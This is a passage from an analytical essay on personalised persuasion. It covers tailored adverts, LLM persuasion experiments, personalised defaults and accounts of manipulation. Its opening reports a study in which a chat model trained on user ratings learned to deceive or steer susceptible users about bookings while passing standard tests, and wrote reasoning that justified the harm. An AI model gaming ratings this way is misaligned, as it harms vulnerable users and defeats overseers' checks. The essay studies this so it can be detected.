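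The evidence comes entirely from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people reward bad replies. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found in a test with real people that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

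This failure is very hard to see in summary figures, partly because ratings go up. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model gives harmful replies to nine in ten of them, only 1.8% of conversations go wrong, and a random sample of 50 conversations will include no harmful ones about 40% of the time. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from before the training.

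The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a company false confidence. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting, where the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

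Reading the model's reasoning is not a dependable check either. When the researchers had it reason in writing before replying, the text nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

More specific checks are more promising. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations of the kind the model trained on, because a general test may not include the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. A company can also send the model the same request from two users who differ only in how they describe themselves, as the researchers did, and compare the replies. It can check what the model told a user about a booking against the booking system's record, which would expose a lie immediately. The record wouldn't show that the model had talked someone out of a trip, but the number of users who give up on booking would rise, and a company that looks only at ratings would miss it.

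## Tailoring to personality and demographic traits, and what it adds

Williams and colleagues' chat model learned to respond differently to susceptible users because using two kinds of reply earned better ratings than using one. An organisation that tailors its messages on purpose does so for the same reason, expecting people to differ enough that several versions will do better than one.

The benefit of tailoring should be measured against the best generic intervention, the single version that works best across everyone, because an organisation can send that without knowing anything about individual recipients. Almost any tailored message looks good compared with a bad message or none. To be worthwhile, tailoring has to beat the best generic version by enough to cover the cost of collecting the data and writing the extra versions.

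### What tailoring has to beat

Suppose a charity has two messages, and half its supporters are introverts and half are extraverts. The table shows how many percentage points each message adds to the share who donate.

| | Introverts | Extraverts | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Message B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The best single message is A, which gains 3 points. If the charity knew everyone's personality, it could send A to the introverts and B to the extraverts and gain (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5 points.

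In practice, the charity has to guess each person's group. If it guesses correctly 70% of the time, introverts gain 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 points and extraverts gain 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7. The average is 3.05, which leaves a tenth of the advantage, or five extra donors for every 10,000 people. If fewer than two thirds of the guesses are right, the charity does worse than it would by sending A to everyone.

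In general, with τₘ(*x*) as the CATE of message *m* for people with characteristics *x*, the most that tailoring can add is

E[maxₘ τₘ(*X*)] − maxₘ E[τₘ(*X*)]

The first term is the average effect when each kind of person gets the message that works best for them, and the second is the average effect when everyone gets the one message that works best overall. The two are equal whenever the same message is best for everybody, however much people differ in their response to it. For example, if message B had moved the two groups by 3 points and 1 point, A would have been better for both, and tailoring would have added nothing even though introverts respond twice as strongly to A as extraverts do. A trait that doesn't help in choosing a message can therefore still help in choosing whom to contact.

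Many experiments compare matched messages with mismatched ones, which makes tailoring look much better. In the charity's case, perfect matching gains 3.5 points and perfect mismatching gains 2, so matching is 75% better. It is 17% better than sending everyone message A. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures what tailoring is worth to the charity.

The charity also has to find out which message suits which group. Each group contains only half the people in a trial, which doubles the variance of its estimate, and subtracting one group's estimate from the other's doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference in effect between the groups therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

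### Estimating traits from digital records

Trait-inference models, like the one Kogan trained on Facebook likes, learn from people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire. Researchers often report a model's accuracy as the correlation, *r*, between its estimated scores and the questionnaire scores. If both follow a bell curve, the chance of placing a person on the correct side of the average is

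1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

With a correlation of 0.3, the charity would classify 60% of people correctly, rising to 67% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.59. It would therefore need a correlation above 0.5 for tailoring to its guesses to beat sending message A to everyone. Extreme scores are easier to classify, so it could also tailor only to people whose estimates are far from the average and send A to the rest.

*Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (2023) repeats the most famous claim about accuracy, that an algorithm with 300 of a person's Facebook likes can judge their personality better than their spouse can. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than a spouse, both could be wrong quite often. The claim also assumes 300 likes, whereas a shop may have data on only five purchases.

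Estimates also go out of date. Liking *Game of Thrones* may have been a good sign of introversion when the series began in 2011, but a poor one once it became popular. Because the models are trained on questionnaire answers, they also reproduce people's mistakes about themselves. Age and gender are easier to establish, since many organisations ask for them, but knowing them for certain does not help if they are only weakly related to what persuades someone.

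Conversations with chatbots are a newer source. ChatGPT's memory stores notes about the user that it can use in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 of these notes from a group of 80 users who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it to research. ChatGPT had created 96% of the notes without a detectable request from the user. About 52% contained psychological information, most often about what the user wanted, and 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. The paper describes one kind of note that records a user's fear of failure in big career decisions.

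The notes mostly stayed close to what people had typed. Dash and colleagues found that 84% were grounded directly in users' own words, using a measure of overlapping wording. They also had a language model judge whether each note followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, someone who asked for bands like Nirvana got the note "User likes Nirvana".

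That tests whether the notes are faithful to the conversation. It does not test trait inference, because the notes are not personality scores and nobody compared them with a questionnaire. A would-be persuader may not need personality scores, though, since a person who has told a chatbot what she is afraid of has revealed something more specific than a score for neuroticism. The study did not test whether such notes make messages more persuasive.

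### Personality-matched adverts on Facebook

The best-known field evidence for tailoring comes from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They ran three advertising campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people, and reported that adverts matched to personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

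Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers relied on likes instead. They used a database of many users' likes and personality questionnaire scores to calculate the average score of the people who liked each page. People who liked *Stargate*, for instance, tended to be introverted, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers then aimed adverts at users connected with the pages that had the highest and lowest average scores.

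The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Some adverts suited extraverts and others introverts, and each kind went to both audiences. These are the purchases per 100,000 women reached, calculated from the paper's totals:

| | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introvert adverts | 15.9 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| Extravert adverts | 8.1 | 14.4 | 11.3 |

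Matched adverts produced about 15 purchases per 100,000 women and mismatched ones about 10. This is the 50% increase, and it amounts to one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached. Clicks did not differ. The extra sales could still be worthwhile because the adverts were cheap. The retailer spent about £8 on advertising per purchase with matched adverts and nearly £13 with mismatched ones.

But no retailer would deliberately mismatch its adverts. Going by the table, if this one had shown everyone the introvert adverts, it would have made about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, so the 15.1 with matching is an improvement of 11%. All of that improvement comes from the extraverted audience, where the difference between 14.4 with extravert adverts and 11.4 with introvert adverts could be due to chance.

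The second campaign, for a crossword app, matched adverts to people's openness. Matching raised clicks by 38% and installations by 31%, from 5.1 to 6.6 per 1,000 people reached. All of the gain in installations came from people low in openness, who installed the app more than twice as often after seeing the low-openness advert as after seeing the high-openness one. People high in openness also installed it slightly more often after seeing the low-openness advert (5.4 per 1,000 against 4.8), though that difference was not significant. On these figures, showing everybody the low-openness advert would have worked at least as well as tailoring.

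Only the third campaign included a company's ordinary advert. That campaign promoted a puzzle game to people who liked similar games, an audience that turned out to be introverted on average. The usual advert promised "intense action", and the new one suggested a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. Installations were 3.2 per 1,000 with the usual advert and 3.7 with the new one. This comes closer to measuring what tailoring adds, but the campaign tested only one advert of each kind, so the new one may have done better because it was better written. Matz and colleagues say they have evidence that general appeal does not explain the whole difference.

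They also consider their results conservative, because they inferred each person's personality from a single like and a full record of likes would give better estimates. That is plausible, but better estimates would not help the crossword company unless it also had an advert that open-minded people preferred.

### Who saw each advert

Dean Eckles, one of the originators of persuasion profiling, joined Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson in objecting that nobody had randomised who saw which advert in these experiments. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected the people within each audience who saw an advert, based on who was likely to respond. The women who saw the introvert adverts may therefore have differed from those who saw the extravert ones, even within the same audience.

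In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that they were unlikely to explain these results. The pattern of results gives the reply some support, because Facebook would have had to find the people likelier to buy from introvert adverts among introverts and from extravert adverts among extraverts. But its software could have done this, since it can learn separately for each combination of advert and audience.

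Braun and Schwartz (2024) later strengthened the general objection by documenting this "divergent delivery" in an online experiment and showing that it can distort the size of a difference between two adverts and even reverse it. Suppose, for example, that advert A persuades 10% of keen shoppers and 2% of casual ones, while advert B persuades 8% and 1%. If the platform shows A to an audience that is 20% keen and B to one that is 80% keen, A persuades 3.6% of its viewers and B persuades 6.6%, so B looks better in the test even though A is more persuasive with both groups.

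This matters less to a company than to a scientist. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) advises advertisers to keep using such tests if they only want to predict which advert will do best on the same platform with the same settings. The retailer could reasonably have kept its matched adverts, but it could not conclude that personality was the reason they sold more, or expect the same gain from an email campaign.

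Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for randomising. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, used 15 randomised Facebook experiments to check methods that compare people who happened to see an advert with similar people who did not. These methods overestimated the adverts' effects, and in half the experiments every method was off by a factor of three.

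### Password nudges matched to decision style

*Nudge me right* (Peer, Egelman and colleagues, 2020), the password study that Mills cites, avoided the delivery problem because the researchers themselves decided who got which nudge. They also measured traits closer to the task than the Big Five, such as whether people depend on others' advice when making decisions, think about future consequences or are comfortable with numbers.

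In the first experiment, about 1,800 people role-played choosing a new email password and saw either one of five nudges or only a warning that their password was weak. A meter showing the password's strength helped people who relied on advice or gave little thought to the future, but had no clear effect on others. The second experiment tested a rule based on these results with 931 new people. One group got either the meter or an estimate of how long a hacker would need to crack the password, depending on which the rule predicted would suit each person. A second group got one of these two nudges at random, and a third got only the warning. The median password in the matched group would take about four times as long to crack as the median in the random group, and 11 times as long as the median in the warning-only group.

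Peer and colleagues also compared the matched group with people randomly assigned the crack-time estimate, which they considered the better of the two nudges, to test tailoring against the best generic nudge instead of a random one. The matched group again had stronger passwords, and the difference was statistically significant. Few studies of tailoring make this comparison.

The gain is suspiciously large, though. The rule predicted that the crack-time estimate would be best for 85% of people, so matching should have changed the nudge for only about 15%. Yet the matched group scored 1.6 points higher on average, on a scale where each point means ten times as many guesses. To produce that difference alone, those 15% would have to score almost 11 points higher on average, making their passwords about 50 billion times as hard to guess. Chance differences between the people in each group are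 a more likely explanation for much of the gain.

The crack-time estimate may not even have been the better nudge in this sample. People randomly assigned to it chose passwords that would take a median of about 1.1 trillion guesses to crack, the same as the group that saw only a warning. The median for the whole random group was 3.1 trillion, so those who got the meter must have done better. The study is still a good model for developing tailored nudges, because it built the rule on one sample and tested it on another. The claim that matching quadruples the effort of cracking a password needs to be tested again with a larger sample, preferably with passwords people have to keep using.

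### Tailored messages from language models

Language models have made it almost free to write a separate message for every kind of person, which used to be expensive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments, with 1,788 people in total, in which messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than messages it had not tailored. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports that political adverts tailored to personality kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

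In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had their demographic details, the odds that they moved towards their opponent's view were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent. This much-quoted figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating GPT-4 at all. It also sounds larger than it is, because it refers to odds. An 81.2% increase in the odds raises a probability of 50% to 64%.

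To isolate tailoring, an experiment has to compare the same model with and without personal information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this on a very large scale. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured how far people's agreement with a policy moved on a scale from 0 to 100. They personalised the conversations in three ways:

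- They gave the model the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it.
- They trained the model on earlier conversations that included such information, along with details such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model to use the same information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no single method added more than 1 point. Other changes to the system had larger effects.

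| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

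The estimate for personalisation is precise (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), so the benefit is probably real, but it is only about a twentieth of the 9.4 points that an average conversation achieved. A campaign would have gained more by changing one line of its instructions to the model than by spending its budget on personal data.

The experiment did not test personality, so it does not contradict the studies that did. The generic version was also a conversation, so the model could respond to what people said they thought. It may already have tailored its replies somewhat without a profile, which would leave less for the profile to add.

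#### The cost of a wrong match

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, included generic, correctly tailored and wrongly tailored messages in the same experiments. Americans read six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Each tailored post addressed one of 24 profiles based on age, gender, politics and religion. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest.

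In the first experiment, with 658 people, correct tailoring did not raise donations significantly above those for generic posts, while wrong tailoring lowered them. In the second, with 642 people, correct tailoring raised donations and wrong tailoring had little effect. Correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1% and wrongly tailored ones 11.0%.

Wrong tailoring more clearly lowered people's opinions of the posts. In both experiments, people rated GPT-4.5's wrongly tailored posts as less persuasive than its generic ones, and its correctly tailored posts as about as persuasive as the generic ones. Wrong tailoring did not significantly change the ratings of human-written posts. This may be because the model followed its instructions about the audience more thoroughly than the human writers did, so the wrong tailoring was more obvious.

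The wrong profiles were as wrong as possible, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Real trait inference usually gets some things right, so the penalty for its errors should be smaller. The gain in the second experiment was also only about a quarter of a cent per post, and much of that may have been diverted from the other charities, because all the charities shared one bonus. Testing whether tailoring increases total giving would require a different experiment.

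### A generic message can be hard to beat

Language models can out-persuade skilled humans without personal data, which suggests that tailoring is not the main source of their persuasive power. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. They gave the systems the same basic instruction to provide information, whoever the participant was. The AI moved opinions on British policies by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000.

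The researchers then used the AI that had beaten the debaters to coach them, and slowed a version of it to the debaters' pace. This slower version wrote about 55 words per message instead of almost 300, and took a minute and a half to reply. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

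Slowing the AI down changed more than the number of claims, so this does not prove that the claims themselves caused the effect. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims might help because one of them is then more likely to appeal to a particular listener. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of appealing to someone. With 12 claims, the chance that at least one appeals is 72%, and with 37 it is 98%. The AI may therefore not need to know which argument suits a listener if the conversation is long enough to try them all.

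An advert or a text message has room for only one or two arguments, so choosing the right one could matter more than in a longer message. This may partly explain why tailored adverts and short messages have produced some of the more encouraging results. No experiment described here has tested this by varying both message length and tailoring.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the results rest on different comparisons. The 50% in the beauty campaign compares matched adverts with mismatched ones, the 81.2% compares a tailored AI with a human, and the 0.43 points compare a tailored AI with the same AI untailored. The first two would be large even if tailoring added little to the best generic message. Someone judging a supplier's claim should ask for results from people randomly assigned the best generic version, and be wary if the only comparison group received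 mismatched messages.

Sample size probably matters too. The 2024 ChatGPT experiments averaged about 250 people each, compared with tens of thousands in the political study. A small experiment can detect only a large effect, so chance has often inflated the effects it finds. The small studies' estimates are likely to shrink when someone repeats them, though the effects may still be real.

Traits also vary in how closely they relate to the decision. Someone's reliance on advice is plausibly relevant to whether a password meter will help, but it is harder to say why a 40-year-old should need a different argument about housing policy from a 50-year-old. As Salvi and colleagues note, tailoring works only if groups respond differently to the same message, and researchers dispute how common such differences are. Kaptein and Eckles's results suggest that tailoring to people's traits can achieve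 little even when people vary a great deal.

Finally, a message can change one outcome without changing another. The beauty adverts changed purchases but not clicks, and the correctly tailored charity posts in the second experiment raised donations without raising GPT-4.5's persuasiveness ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated. A company that tests tailored messages by asking people how convincing they are could therefore pick the wrong ones.

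### From experiments to ordinary life

People in survey experiments have agreed to take part and are usually paid, so they read what they are shown. In the 2026 contest, the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long without being paid.

Tailoring a message to make it more persuasive adds little if few people read it. Suppose a message moves its readers by 10 points, but only 2% of recipients read it. The average effect across all recipients is 0.2 points. Making the message 5% more persuasive through tailoring raises this to 0.21, whereas increasing readership from 2% to 3% raises it to 0.3. Tailoring could be more valuable for getting people's attention, and the extra clicks on the crossword advert may be an example, but getting attention is not the same as changing people's minds.

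The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI had also raised much more for Save the Children than professional fundraisers had, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. These follow-ups measured persuasion in general, so they don't show whether the effects of tailored messages last longer.

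Real adverts can still change beliefs. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) reports 48 quasi-experiments, which lack full random assignment, on topics including climate change and election fraud. In 46 of them, people who had seen the adverts were more likely to give the answer the adverts supported. Adverts using different types of appeal worked about equally well. Different appeals might still have suited different people, but a campaign would have little reason to expect much from switching appeals.

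An organisation that already tailors its messages can measure what tailoring adds by sending a random share of people the best generic version instead. For adverts, this test may need a great many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 13.6 purchases per 100,000 with its best single set of adverts and 15.1 with matching, the beauty retailer would have to reach about 10 million women in each group, more than six times as many in total as its original campaign reached.

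## Judging whose interest is served and whether the person is manipulated

If the beauty retailer runs this test and finds that matching sells more, it still will not know whether the extra customers were glad they bought. Nor will it know whether the adverts gave them a reason to buy or played on a weakness.

Whether an intervention leaves a person better off is a separate question from whether it respects their own judgement, and a reviewer needs to ask both. An intervention can pass on one and fail on the other. The spending reminder that Thunström and colleagues tested was honest, but it led tightwads to spend even less than they wanted to. Li and Yin's helpful explanations improved people's decisions, but the numbers in them did not describe how the AI had reached its advice.

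El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, similarly distinguish between harm caused by the outcome of persuasion and harm caused by the process. In one of their examples, someone is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal but cannot know whether the child is allergic to an ingredient. If the child falls ill, the outcome is bad even though nobody manipulated anyone.

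### Better off by whose judgement

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", so the designer's opinion is not enough. If an employer thinks everyone should save 8% of their pay, but an employee has good reason to clear her credit card first, a nudge towards 8% fails this standard for her. So does a pre-ticked box for travel insurance that a customer would never have wanted, however profitable it is for the airline.

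People's judgements vary with the moment, though. A smoker who wants to quit in the morning may want a cigarette by the evening. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein gives more weight to the judgement people make on reflection, because unreflective choices can make their lives worse, and they recognise this when they have a chance to think.

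He also describes research on students who wanted perhaps $50 or $100 to stay off social media for a month, but said they would pay to do so if everyone else in their group stayed off too. Each student's daily use makes sense while the others are online, but it is poor evidence that the student is glad the apps exist. For similar reasons, clicks are a poor guide to what people want.

Asking people afterwards also has a weakness, because the intervention may have changed what they want. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the long-term recommender performed very well when judged by people's final tastes but badly when judged by their original ones. A careful designer therefore asks people beforehand what they are trying to achieve and later whether they are happy with the result.

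### Fitting the default to the person

Sunstein's case for personalised defaults follows from this standard. If people judge their own interests differently, a single default can suit only some of them, and many of the others will keep it because they never get round to changing it. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) argues that because consumers care about different things, they need a high degree of both personalisation and freedom to choose something else.

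In another paper, Sunstein (2024) applies the idea to home energy reports, which are meant to save households money and reduce pollution. Some people dislike these reports so much that they would pay not to receive them. Suppose that out of 100 households, 60 value the report at £5 each and 40 would pay £3 each to avoid it. Sending it to everyone produces a net benefit of £300 − £120 = £180, whereas sending it only to the 60 who value it produces £300.

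That sum leaves out the neighbours, who also benefit from cleaner air. An energy company might have good reason to send the report to some people who do not want it, but it would then be acting for the public and should not justify the report as a favour to the recipient.

#### When the model learns a mistake

The main objection to personalised defaults is that a model trained on past choices may learn people's mistakes and perpetuate them. Suppose an employee, Maya, was enrolled in a pension at 2% of pay by her first employer, and meant to raise the rate but never did. When she changes jobs after six years, her new employer's model predicts from her record that she prefers 2% and makes that her default. She leaves it alone again, which adds a seventh year of apparent evidence. A colleague who chose 2% after working out what he could afford would have the same record.

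Sunstein's chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is about "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose products or plans. He warns that these systems might show behavioural biases themselves.

One reply is that a uniform default can also be a mistake, and it applies the same mistake to everybody. Someone building a personalised default can at least decide which choices to learn from. Choices that people made actively, knowing the costs, and were still happy with a year later are better evidence of their interests than choices they made passively.

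Sunstein's choice engines would also correct for missing information and for "internalities", the harm people do to their future selves. For example, an engine could show someone buying a cheap fridge what it will cost to run for ten years. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that these corrections can help people overcome their biases while preserving their autonomy.

But then somebody has to decide which choices were mistakes, and Maya's colleague would not welcome an engine that corrected his. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of Sunstein's paper, argues that the engine's "greatest danger is that it works". It says the classical liberal case for free choice assumes that people know what is best for them, and that a system that can choose better for people than they can undermines this assumption. People who always get a good default may also stop checking it, and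 then nobody would notice when it stopped being good.

An employer can test whether its model has learned inertia. It can ask a random sample of staff to choose a pension rate with no default, after showing them what each rate would mean for their pay now and their income later. If the model would have given 2% to many people who choose 6%, the employer should not use it to set defaults. Asking all staff to choose again every few years would also give people like Maya a chance to change their rate.

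### What makes an influence manipulative

Changing someone's behaviour for a good purpose can still involve methods that fail to respect that person. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several accounts of manipulation and disagree about what is wrong with it.

#### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily notice it by thinking about why they are making a decision. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative, because people usually know when someone is trying to persuade or force them. The vulnerabilities can be biases that most people share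 or vulnerabilities specific to a person, such as a teenager's insecurity.

On this account, a nutrition label is a nudge that isn't manipulative, because it is open and helps people think. Putting the healthier food at eye level is "plausibly manipulative", because it relies on a bias and is meant to work without people noticing.

Manipulation might still be justified when it leads people towards their own goals. But Susser and colleagues argue that it always does some harm, because it leaves people unable to understand why they act as they do. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit disappears overnight. The person would be pleased, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause.

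*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to an article linking hidden influence to lost autonomy, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy rather than assume it does by definition.

#### Influence that does not engage reflection

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation, which makes manipulation a matter of degree. The word "sufficiently" is vague, but he includes it deliberately, because without it the definition would cover even a friend who recommends a film in a cheerful voice.

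One of Sunstein's examples is a health warning that a person's risk of dying from heart disease will triple. If the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the warning is true, but its wording is more likely to frighten people than to help them weigh the risk. He considers this mildly manipulative, and possibly justified if it saves lives. He thinks the ethical objection is stronger when the manipulator acts out of self-interest and when the manipulation succeeds in bypassing people's judgement.

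He also argues that people usually know their own interests best, so someone who wanted to help them would normally inform them. A person who avoids informing them may well have other aims.

In the 2026 interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, he describes manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. He demonstrates it by saying how sad he will be if people dislike his book. Everyone can see what he is doing, so this kind of manipulation does not have to be hidden.

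#### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* starts from the point that manipulation can be open. He borrows an example in which a worker wants to beat a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to a promotion. The worker drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding why. She relapses and loses the promotion. Klenk thinks this is clearly manipulation.

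He adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation whenever the victim finds out. Whether someone has manipulated another person would then depend on how alert the victim is. Victims could also seem partly to blame for not having noticed.

On Klenk's own account, someone manipulates people by aiming for an effect without choosing the method in order to show them what reasons they have. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he calls it indifference, because a manipulator may plan very carefully. A politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is manipulating voters on this account, and would switch to bad arguments if those worked better.

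Klenk also applies the account to YouTube's system for suggesting the next video, whose function is to keep people watching. Its suggestions are not explained by any aim of giving people a reason to watch, so the system can count as manipulative whatever its designers intended. He does not treat manipulation as always wrong, since parents often influence small children in this way and may be right to do so.

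### Nudges that keep changing

Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, focuses more on what happens when nudges become personal and update themselves than on defining manipulation. She compares a speed hump with the directions in Google Maps. The hump is the same for every vehicle, including an ambulance responding to an emergency. Drivers are free to ignore Google Maps, but if they miss a turn, it works out a new route and directs them along it.

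Yeung calls nudges of this second kind hypernudges. They adjust to what the person does and to trends among all other users, and they send data back to the designer, who can use it for other purposes. She argues that this makes them far more powerful than a fixed nudge, and that ordinary ways of limiting power do not work well on them. A regular customer can learn that the cafeteria always puts the salad first, but not the layout of an app that changes as she gets used to it.

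Even if each message in a hypernudge is an ordinary nudge, the series responds to feedback and can do something that no single message does. In the trust game that Dezfouli and colleagues studied, the profit-seeking algorithm repaid people generously until they trusted it and then kept their money. A reviewer who looked at only one early repayment would have seen it as generous and missed the strategy.

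In *Taking the Person Seriously*, Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023) describe how early personalisation systems asked people what they liked, later ones recorded what they did, and those based on reinforcement learning now adjust people's surroundings to earn the highest reward. In the mathematics of these systems, the user is part of an environment to be controlled. They argue that personalisation research has paid little attention to the possibility that users' preferences will shift towards whatever suits the platform.

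### Three cases

The accounts are easier to compare on particular cases:

- A college predicts that a student will forget to renew her financial aid. It texts her "Your application is due on Friday" at four in the afternoon, when she usually answers messages.
- An insurer infers from people's browsing that some of them are anxious. It shows them "Who would look after your children?", and shows everyone else a price.
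- A betting company predicts that a compulsive gambler who has stopped for three weeks is close to relapsing. It sends him a free bet that evening.

Some of these are close to examples in the literature. Sunstein says that reminding someone of a bill is not manipulation, and that manipulators often make the failure to buy life insurance vivid and unappealing. Susser and colleagues would condemn a psychiatrist for targeting adverts at people who seemed depressed and timing them for the hours when those people felt worst. The table shows what each account implies.

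| | Reminder | Insurance advert | Free bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Acceptable: it is open and makes up for a weakness | Manipulative if people cannot tell that it targets their anxiety | Manipulative if the gambler does not realise why it came that evening |
| Sunstein | Acceptable: it draws attention to a useful fact | More manipulative the more fear replaces thought about cost and need | Very manipulative, and self-interested |
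| Klenk | Depends on how the college chose it | Manipulative if the insurer cared only about what sells | Manipulative |
| Yeung | Little objection to one text, more if the system keeps learning how to move her | Objectionable: covert and commercially motivated | Objectionable, and worse if the offers keep adapting |

Klenk would judge even this harmless-looking reminder differently from the others. Suppose one college asks its staff which facts students need and then tests several ways of stating them. Another lets an algorithm choose from thousands of messages by renewal rate alone. Both send the same text. On Klenk's account, only the second college is manipulating its students, because it would have sent "Your family will be ashamed of you" if that had led more of them to renew.

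It seems odd that the same words could be manipulative from one college and not from the other, when the student cannot tell the difference. The account could also cover almost every message a company chooses by A/B testing, and Klenk acknowledges that it is hard to keep the category from being too broad. But it does identify a fact that a reviewer should want to know, that the second college has no rule to stop its next message from being cruel or false.

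The accounts disagree about how much openness would improve the insurance advert. If the insurer added "You are seeing this because we think you worry a lot", Susser and colleagues would have less to object to, because the influence would no longer be hidden. Sunstein and Klenk could object as much as before, since the advert would still frighten people instead of informing them. The advert's content also matters, because its question might help a parent with small children and no savings see that she has a good reason to think about life insurance, whereas an anxious person with no dependants has no such reason.

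All the accounts can condemn the free bet, but two complications affect them differently. In one, the gambler knows exactly what the company is doing and gives in anyway. Susser and colleagues would say that, strictly speaking, the company tried to manipulate him but failed. The case resembles Klenk's example of the recovering alcoholic, and the gambler's insight does not seem to make the company's conduct much better.

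The second complication is that perhaps nobody at the company decided to target relapses. An algorithm trained to increase deposits may have found that free bets worked best on certain evenings, much as Williams and colleagues' chat model learned to single out susceptible users. Susser and colleagues and Sunstein both define manipulation as intentional, so on their accounts there may be none until someone at the company notices the pattern and lets it continue. On Klenk's account, the system's function is enough. Whichever definition is right, the free bet fails the test of ends, and ignorance should not excuse a company that never looks for such patterns.

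The accounts agree that Li and Yin's helpful explanations were manipulative, even though the aim was good and people's decisions improved. Participants could not tell that the numbers did not come from the AI, they could not reflect soundly on false numbers, and the search chose the numbers purely for their effect. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, insists on separating the question of when manipulation is justified from the question of what it is. This manipulation would be hard to justify without first trying an honest alternative, such as telling people that the AI is often wrong in cases like this one.

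### The defence that everyone adapts to an audience

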